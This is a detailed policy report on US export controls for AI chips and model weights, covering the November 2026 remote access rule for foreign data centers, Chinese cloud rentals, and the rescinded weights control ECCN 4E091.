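If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometers away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the response but not speed it up, so the chip cannot appear closer than it is unless someone has copied its key.

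A slow response proves little, because network traffic can also cause delays, and a chip that is switched off or offline does not respond. For Megaspeed, such a check could have shown within days which of the 136,000 chips were running in Malaysia and given investigators a list of the rest. It would not have shown who was renting them. It also does not cover chips already sold, unless their makers can add the function through software.

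By late November 2026, the Chip Security Act was on course to become part of the annual defense bill, with support from OpenAI and other large AI developers, ChinaTechNews.com reported.

### Subsidiaries that are not on the list

BIS had to name Megaspeed's affiliates one by one because it has long treated subsidiaries as separate legal entities, so a listing normally covers only the company it names. Exporters should treat a listed parent as a warning sign, but the parent's license requirement does not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. Setting up a new company takes days, but adding it to the Entity List requires a decision by a committee from several departments.

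BIS closed this gap for a few weeks in 2025. Its affiliates rule, published on September 30, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule added their shares together, so if one listed company owned 30 percent of a distributor and another owned 25 percent, the distributor was covered even though neither controlled it alone. Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their customers, and many complained that they could not do so reliably in countries with poor company records.

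In October 2025, China announced much broader export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. In the truce that followed, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the affiliates rule's suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the truce. China reciprocated by extending its own suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organizations for two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).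 The affiliates rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts.

The missing rule matters less for advanced AI chips, because any company with a parent headquartered in China already needs a license for them, whether or not BIS has listed the parent. It matters more for goods outside 3A090, such as weaker chips and many machine parts, and for subsidiaries of listed companies that are not Chinese on paper. If Megaspeed counts as Singaporean and opens a new subsidiary in the Philippines, neither the November listing nor the five-country requirement automatically covers that subsidiary. A seller who knew that the chips were for Megaspeed would still need a license, but BIS would have to prove that the seller knew.

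## Renting chips in the cloud: the remote access rule of November 2026

When a Chinese developer rents chips abroad, the chips stay in a country such as Indonesia or Norway and only data crosses the border, so the developer doesn't need to hide a shipment or invent a buyer. Until November 19, 2026, such rentals generally needed no American license, even for Blackwell chips.

### Who rented chips, and where

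INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Measured by TPP, those chips equal about 34,000 H100s, or roughly two-fifths of the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger data center.

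ByteDance rented chips in several places. Tan writes that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) reports, based on company filings, that ByteDance also used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. The British cloud company Nscale had signed the contract with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in the documents for its planned American stock listing, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer.

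All of this was legal. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power now being built in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn officials' attention to the practice.

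### Why no license was necessary

Since 2009, BIS had treated rented computing as a service outside the EAR, not as an export. It could still have restricted rentals indirectly by writing conditions into export licenses for the chips, but Tan points out that it had not used this authority. The authority was also of little use where Chinese companies rented most, because a local company in Indonesia, Japan or Norway needed no license for its chips.

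One important exception came in May 2025, when BIS warned that exporters could need a license if they knew that a data center would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier could seldom know that about a start-up training models for finance.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency powers against cyberattacks instead of export law, so it could cover data centers inside the United States. But it would not have required a license to serve an ordinary Chinese customer. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the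 executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the department never issued a final rule.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also included limited steps on cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS filed the text for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect when the government published it on November 19. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. A data center can serve these companies without a license below that threshold, and above it BIS reviews applications case by case. Some news reports wrongly describe the rule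 as simply preventing foreign data centers from serving Chinese companies.

The requirement covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, and certain related products, software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also does not cover chips below the 3A090 limits, such as the H20, no matter how many a supplier ships to one data center. This leaves a gap for running finished models, which the H20 does well.

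Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts normally fall outside the EAR, but that exemption does not apply under section 744.24. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule by using a Taiwanese server with an Nvidia chip inside.

The rule applies only if the supplier knows about the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a company that sells 5,000 chips to a provider whose only large customer is Tencent can't claim it didn't know. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

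The test applies to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based there. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary Spring therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers "direct or indirect access," so ByteDance could not avoid it by renting through an independent reseller if the supplier knew who was behind the contract.

**Linked data centers.** Facilities count together toward the threshold if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole." An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several linked buildings. The connection can be purely digital, so the buildings may be in different cities.

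**Later changes of use.** If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, the change can require a license. The owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer is responsible for getting it, even if they had no part in the original export. Exporters under the older rules mostly had to consider the sale itself, but a cloud company now has to monitor its customers for as long as it has the chips.

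Data centers that provided more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Whether they meet that deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS decides.

BIS's method limits how it can penalize existing providers, because a data center that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips does not export, reexport or transfer anything. BIS therefore threatens operators who miss the deadline with "future export restrictions" instead of treating the service itself as an unlicensed export. That threat is serious for a growing cloud company, which will want Nvidia's next chips, but less serious for an operator that has all the chips it needs and plans to run them until they wear out.

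The rule also contains statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. Those statements matter even to operators that stop serving Chinese customers, because BIS could use them in an enforcement case about past shipments.

The rule requires no license for computing that serves commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users of online shops and social media see next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced models. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also develop leading AI models.

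### The threshold in chips

An H100 and an H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, and a B200 has about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At eight chips per server, that is about 95 servers of the older type or 42 of the newer. The known rentals are far larger. The INF Tech figure below is based on the assumption that its Blackwell chips are about as fast as B200s.

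| Customer and place | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance, Norway | More than 2,000 B200 | More than 72 million | More than 6 |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 |

All three would need licenses if they started now, assuming each customer's chips are in one data center or in linked ones and the supplier knows who will use them. The Norwegian case is the clearest example of what the rule adds. Norway is an American ally and not among the five countries where nearly every foreign buyer now needs a license, so a shipment of B200s to a British company there would not otherwise need one.

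It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China in one place and for "companies" in another. The law firm Wiley Rein uses the singular in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural and treats the threshold as a limit on access at the data center as a whole. If the limit applied to each customer, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. A limit on the total would allow it to serve only one of them.

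A cautious operator will count the total, because the rule uses the word "aggregate" for TPP and an operator that guesses wrong could lose access to future chips. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Cloud customers often share a pool of chips, and the operator may struggle to prove how much of it the Chinese customers could use.

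TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a day is over the limit, while one who rents 750 for three years is under it. Time can make up for much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.788 million hours of work on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A customer with 757 such chips, just under the limit, could do the same amount of work in

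2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about 153 days.

So a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 in about five months on chips rented without a license. V3 is two years old, and the largest American developers now use far more computing power, so the threshold keeps Chinese renters well behind the frontier. But it still allows them plenty of computing power to adapt existing models, run experiments and serve customers.

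### Splitting the work, hiding the owner, relabeling the job

A customer who wants more than the threshold allows can divide its work among several providers. To stay within the threshold at each site, Tencent would need to spread 15,000 B200s across at least 46 separate sites, while INF Tech could do it with seven. Those seven would count as linked if one operator ran and connected them all, but if seven unrelated companies ran them, each would see only a customer renting 330 chips. The customer could connect the sites itself, arguably making them a unified whole, without any of the providers necessarily knowing.

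Splitting work across sites slows training most, because training needs constant traffic between chips and distance delays it. Running a finished model is much easier to split, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. The same is true of generating attempts in reinforcement learning. These two tasks take up a growing share of computing, so splitting is more practical than it would have been in 2022.

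BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover many small customers whom nobody suspects of training advanced models. It could also have providers report Chinese customers below the threshold, so that officials could add up their rentals. Tan makes a similar proposal, with strict identity checks for known Entity List companies and their affiliates, and an audit once any renter passes a certain amount of computing.

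Every rule based on who owns a company is vulnerable to hidden ownership, and renting chips makes the owner easier to hide. A renter doesn't need the warehouse and freight agent that a smuggler does, just a bank account and an internet connection, and can use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. The Nscale case involved little concealment, since a provider would have had good reason to look up its largest customer, but a shell company with a nominee owner in Dubai would be harder to trace.

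Some companies may also fall outside the definition without deceiving anyone. A founder could move a Chinese start-up's headquarters to Singapore and own it personally, with no Chinese parent company, while the staff and most of the investors remain in Beijing. Under the rule, data centers are supposed to check for Chinese ownership and control, but the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Operators will have to judge whether the headquarters listed in a customer's contract is the real one.

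The exemption for recommender systems is hard to enforce because recommendation and language models run on the same chips, and a customer can switch from one to the other within minutes. Providers could often tell the difference from patterns of use, but cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. If ByteDance rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia to recommend videos and uses them at night to train a chatbot, the provider may never find out. If it does, the change of use requires a license. A provider that avoids checking runs a legal risk, but investigators would first have to show that it had reason to check.

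### Data centers on American soil

None of these methods is necessary in the United States, because an American seller that supplies chips to a data center in Virginia is not making an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Tan adds that the same is true when the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips from an American cloud provider or have a subsidiary build its own data center there. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule targets arrangements "involving data centers in third countries."

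Chinese companies already rent chips in American data centers, though less than in data centers outside the United States. In December 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, published an estimate of six routes by which China gets AI computing power. Data centers in the United States are the smallest of these routes and provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips, according to the Fortune article *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of that access goes to ByteDance, which the center estimates will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

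If those chips are about as fast as B200s, 60,000 of them have 180 times the computing power at which a foreign data center would need a license. They would equal about 136,000 H100s, more than Horinger's estimated capacity. Some of the chips may be used for TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, rather than for developing Chinese models.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of the total. If ByteDance makes up half to all of the American share, and that share is 13 percent, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 460,000 to 920,000 Blackwell chips worldwide. Even the lower figure equals about a million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for all chips smuggled through 2025. But both figures depend on the one for ByteDance, which could be off by a factor of three or more, so they show only that renting is probably at least as important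 as smuggling.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) had earlier calculated, similarly, that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be increasing China's AI computing by more than 60 percent. This figure rests on an assumed share, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real one. The rental business is also growing. Rogelberg reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029, although that forecast depends on how BIS uses its new powers.

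Chinese customers who lose their foreign providers may move to American ones, a risk Tan warned of in May 2026, six months before BIS restricted only foreign providers. Chinese customers have so far preferred third countries, most likely because American agencies have more legal and practical means of monitoring them inside the United States. That preference will weaken if American providers become their only source of advanced chips.

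### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by Republican congressman Mike Lawler, would change the definition that caused the gap by treating remote access to controlled chips as a kind of export. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, regardless of where the chip was or when it had arrived there. This would let BIS regulate ByteDance's rentals in Virginia and act directly against a foreign data center that kept serving an old customer after the 90 days. Providers that broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties.

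The bill would give BIS a new authority and let the agency decide how to use it, so little would change for customers unless BIS wrote new regulations. That discretion worries industry groups and foreign governments, who would have to rely on the restraint of whoever runs the agency. Without limits, the controls could reach a French company that stores its accounts with an American cloud provider. Tan suggests limiting them to the chips that BIS already restricts for export, which would spare streaming, storage and other ordinary services.

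A first version of the bill passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package on China but stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026, but it had not become law as of early December. Renting chips in the United States was still legal then. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

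### The case against cloud controls

The argument for controlling rentals is that a developer can train a model equally well on a chip in Jakarta and on the same chip in Shanghai, so restricting sales alone controls only where the chip is located. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with the premise when he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. But he drew the opposite conclusion, calling remote access "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole.

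Opponents of cloud controls emphasize the practical differences between renting a chip and owning one. A country can't seize or study a rented chip housed abroad, and the chip's owner can switch it off. A military can't put it into a weapon that has to work without a network connection. Above all, the United States can cut off access later, which it can't do with a chip that is already in China. Tan describes this as a lever that the administration can pull only once. If the administration had waited until Chinese developers depended more heavily on rented chips, or until their models became more dangerous, cutting them off would have done more damage. Acting early gives China time to replace what it loses.

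But a threat to cut off access later has little force if the customer has already trained the model it wanted. The weights remain after the rental ends, and the developer can copy them to China. The November 2026 rule also gives BIS more room to adjust access than the argument implies. Because BIS decides case by case, it can approve many applications now and fewer later, or offer approvals in negotiations with Beijing. Supporters expected that China, with fewer ways to get strong chips, would have more reason to bargain for licensed ones.

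Intelligence gathering is another reason for restraint. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that trains its models on their computers could be revealing its progress to American agencies. Nobody outside the agencies can say how valuable this is. The argument is much stronger for American providers than for Indonesian or Japanese ones, over which American law has less power. It therefore supports access to data centers in Virginia more than access to those in Southeast Asia, and the November rule happens to leave the former open and close the latter.

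Some opponents think the problem is too small to justify the trouble. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models of 2026, but those chips have about two and a half times the peak computing power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Tencent's rental is more than six times larger than INF Tech's, so the argument holds for INF Tech alone but not for the rentals taken together.

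The cost to foreign cloud companies is easier to show. Nscale earned almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from a single ByteDance subsidiary. Morales reports that the contract helped it win deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft, so Chinese revenue helped a Western company grow large enough to serve American AI developers. Providers elsewhere have built data centers for Chinese customers on long contracts and now have to ask BIS whether they may honor those contracts. They also have to pay for the customer checks, which BIS has too few staff to do itself, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has found in its work on ordinary hardware exports.

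If American chips come with so many obligations, a provider in Malaysia may prefer Chinese ones. Tan considers this a long-term danger, because the market for shared data centers is growing faster in Southeast Asia than elsewhere and a country that builds on Huawei's equipment may also adopt Chinese technical standards. In the short term, Huawei has few chips to export, so a provider that turns to it in 2026 would probably wait a long time for weaker chips. American companies can also buy many of the chips that Southeast Asian providers don't buy. The largest have committed more than $21 billion to AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

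The most immediate risk is Chinese retaliation, and the threat is credible because China has retaliated successfully before. It answered the affiliates rule of 2025 with controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended the rule within six weeks. China produces 93 percent of the world's rare earth magnets, which American weapons makers need. Washington published the remote access rule during the truce that followed that dispute, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

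### How Chinese companies responded

Chinese companies began to prepare before BIS published anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported on November 12 that some had contacted data center operators abroad to reserve capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, who said the companies feared that the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress.

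A contract signed that week gives the companies less protection than they probably hoped, because BIS did not exempt existing arrangements. A provider that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold still needs a license by February. A provider that had reserved capacity for them but not yet received the chips needs a license before its supplier can ship, though certain shipments already on their way have a 30-day allowance.

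Computing power was scarce in China that month. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek limited the daily use of its free service, restricted the length of users' messages and cut off long conversations, which take the most computing. The new rule is very unlikely to have caused these limits so soon, since existing providers could continue into February. But the limits show how little spare capacity at least one leading Chinese developer had when the rule arrived.

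Smugglers may benefit from the shortage, because a developer that loses a legal rental has more reason to pay smugglers' prices. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Fortune that the new license requirements in Southeast Asia would probably push smuggling networks toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

### Two forecasts of the computing gap

Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, published *Recursive Self-Denial* on December 2, 2026. The report estimates how different policies would affect the American lead. It compares the AI computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

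In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the government strictly enforces the controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The result for 2030 depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The table shows how many times larger the American side would be.

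| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licenses | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China's factories do badly, the choice of policy matters enormously, because most of Chinese developers' computing power would then come from rented and imported chips. If the factories do well, China narrows the gap under either policy, and strict enforcement gains the United States much less. The estimates don't show whether enforcement would itself speed up the factories, as Nvidia argues. If it did, the figure might realistically be 5 under both policies, and the restrictions would have gained the United States only a few years.

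People disagree about how much those few years matter, and Rhodium traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls expect that models may soon be able to develop their successors without human help, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead. On that view, the gap in 2027 matters most, and strict enforcement almost doubles it. Huang and his allies expect AI to keep improving gradually, in which case China's dependence on American chips in 2030 would matter more than a temporary lead.

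Strict enforcement and a deal that sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies both require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting. If Chinese customers can rent the same chips more freely in Jakarta, enforcement fails and the deal achieves little. The November 2026 rule is therefore compatible with either policy. It could lead to a general refusal of licenses, or it could move Chinese customers into American data centers, where BIS requires no license and intelligence agencies have better access.

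Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers keep the administration from committing to either. Meanwhile, China would keep building its own chip industry. The first real evidence of BIS's intentions will be how it handles applications from existing providers, who need answers by February 17.

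## Model weights: a control written in 2025 and never enforced

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Japan or Virginia keeps the weights of the model it trained on them after the rental ends. From January 2025 to November 2026, the EAR had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It required a license to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to any country, with exceptions for close allies, but BIS never enforced it.

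### Why a file of numbers matters

Before training, a model's weights are arbitrary and its answers are meaningless. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the answers become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that a model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Producing an advanced model's weights, however, takes thousands of chips running for months, and anyone who obtains the weights can skip that step.

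The file itself is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A terabyte fits into the memory of 11 H20s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run this model for a small number of users. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen copy of an American model would therefore benefit from training chips it could never have bought, and could run the copy on chips that Nvidia once sold in China without a license.

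BIS was also concerned that a person who has a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, such as the training developers usually give a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its model over a network, but it can't take back the weights once someone has a copy. BIS warned that a terrorist group could gain permanent access to everything a model can do.

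### What 10^26 operations takes

ECCN 4E091 applied to models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The count included the main training run and any later training, but not data collection or preparation.

BIS illustrated the count with a simple model. For each piece of training data, a computer does about two operations per weight to produce an answer and four more to work out how to correct the weight:

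operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data.

For a language model, the pieces are tokens. A model with a trillion weights, all of them used for every token, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

If a developer gets 40 percent of the H100's peak of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, the threshold takes

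10^26 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 253 billion chip-seconds,

or about 70 million chip-hours. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. It would keep 32,500 H100s busy for 90 days and cost about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. With 8-bit numbers, a developer could finish in as little as half the time, because this count, unlike TPP, makes no adjustment for bit length.

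The next table applies the same calculation to the computing power described in earlier sections. It assumes that every chip works on a single training run.

| Computing power | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data center at the rental threshold of November 2026 | 758 | 10.6 years |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 | 3.9 years |
| Tencent's rental from a Japanese provider | 34,000 | 86 days |
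| Huawei's data center at Horinger | 81,000 | 36 days |
| ByteDance's estimated rentals in the United States | 136,000 | 22 days |

A Chinese company that stays under the new rental threshold is therefore far from able to train a model that 4E091 would have covered. A company with one of the largest known rentals could train one in weeks or months.

BIS chose training computation as the measure because it is a rough guide to a model's ability and because developers set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether the entry applied. BIS left out smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

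BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a small model might take only 10^24 operations to train but learn mostly from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26. The small model would count as having used more than 2 × 10^26.

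### A threshold tied to the best open model

The entry covered only closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. Small companies and independent researchers could build on them, and outsiders could study their dangers.

People who adapted an open model were mostly exempt too. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of their own training, or more if the best open model was advanced enough, and keep the result unpublished without coming under the entry. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the figure as 2 × 10^25.)

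Open models also determined which closed models BIS would control. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. If matching that open model would take 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though that is three times the basic threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. It added that the limit for the exemption should not fall as training methods improved, so that an exempt model would not later become controlled.

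### Who could receive weights

BIS created a license exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. If they took certain security measures, these companies could receive controlled weights at home or in most other countries, but not in China or anywhere else in Country Group D:5. An American company could therefore store its model in a data center in Brazil to serve customers there, but sending the weights to a Brazilian company required a license that BIS would presumptively deny. India, Poland and Switzerland were also not partners.

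The rule did not require licenses for foreign employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so a Chinese engineer at a California laboratory could still work with the weights. BIS also placed no new restrictions on using a model over a network, because it wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models without holding copies of them.

The control also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips that fell under the EAR. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American license to send the weights to an Indian company. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have changed this.

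These provisions would have restricted Chinese cloud rentals differently from the November 2026 rule, by controlling where trained weights could be sent. Tencent could have trained a model in Japan, but sending the weights to Shenzhen would have been a reexport that needed a license. The same transfer from a data center in Virginia would have been an export. BIS warned American cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they trained such a model for a Chinese company's American subsidiary without asking whether the subsidiary planned to send the weights abroad. The 2025 rule would therefore have closed part of the gap that remains open for data centers on American soil.

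A Chinese developer could still easily avoid the rule by publishing its weights. Several of China's leading developers do this anyway, so the rule would have had little effect on them. It would have mattered more to companies that wanted to keep their best models private.

### Twenty-two months on the books

Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind and replace the rule, arguing that it stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it.

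The announcement was only a press release. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the EAR would stay the same until BIS published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Exporters still faced a legal requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce, and the law firm Pillsbury said they had to make their own decisions about the risk. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit agency to determine whether the press release was a rule, which Commerce would have had to submit to Congress before it took effect.

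BIS planned to complete the formal rescission by the end of the 2026 fiscal year on September 30, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rescission came seven weeks later in the remote access rule of November 19, which deleted 4E091 and did not replace it with another control on weights.

### What can still apply to a transfer

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR as EAR99 items. Exporters still need a license to send them to embargoed countries such as Cuba and to many organizations on the Entity List, such as Huawei. They also need one if they know the recipient will use the weights for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS based its May 2025 warning to chip suppliers on these same catch-all controls. BIS issued the warning on the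 day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

Other provisions restrict what Americans do, regardless of the item involved. An American engineer may need a license to help a Chinese military intelligence unit train a model, even if the model is Chinese and the work uses no American chips or files.

Outside these cases, an American company could lawfully sell the weights of its best model to an online shop in Beijing. No leading developer is likely to do so, because the buyer could become a competitor. The end of 4E091 matters more in practice for storage abroad, since American companies can now keep copies of their weights in foreign data centers without meeting the security conditions BIS had written.

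### ChatBIT and the limits of a license agreement

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by Pakistan Today.

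The version they used had 13 billion weights. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. A university department could easily do this much training.

Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but those terms were a contract between Meta and whoever downloaded the file. Meta could in theory have sued, though it had little prospect of enforcing a judgment against a Chinese military institute. It also had no technical way to disable a copy on someone else's computer.

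Export law gave the US government no better remedy. Llama's terms banned military use but allowed users to pass on copies, so the weights counted as published. This put them outside the EAR, and the end-use controls on military intelligence did not apply to them. If an American had sent the same weights privately to the same researchers before Meta released them, those controls could have required a license.

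The 2025 rule would not have covered ChatBIT even if Meta had kept the weights secret. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, identifies the base model as Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 operations,

about one 640th of the threshold.

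ChatBIT is good evidence that military researchers in China could use an American model freely, but weak evidence that they gained much from it. The paper did not specify exactly how the army would use the chatbot, and a model of that size was already far from the frontier in 2024. Meta denied that the work had military applications, according to Mobile World Live.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, argued that the world would settle on an open AI standard and that it should be American, according to Fortune (2024). Meta had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but part of what Clegg warned about has happened, since the best open models now come from Chinese developers.

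### Would a new control work?

The case for controlling weights is that they are the most concentrated form of AI capability. BIS has to track hundreds of thousands of chips to prevent a rival from training a frontier model, and a single leaked file of weights can defeat that effort. It seems odd for the United States to control the chips used to train a model but let anyone export the model itself.

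An export license covers transfers that an owner chooses to make. It does not stop spies or bribed employees from stealing model weights, and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. The 2025 rule could improve protection for copies stored abroad, but it required no security measures at data centers inside the United States, where storing a file is not an export. A thief could target a copy there instead. To prevent theft, the government would have to set security standards for developers, which export law is not designed to do.

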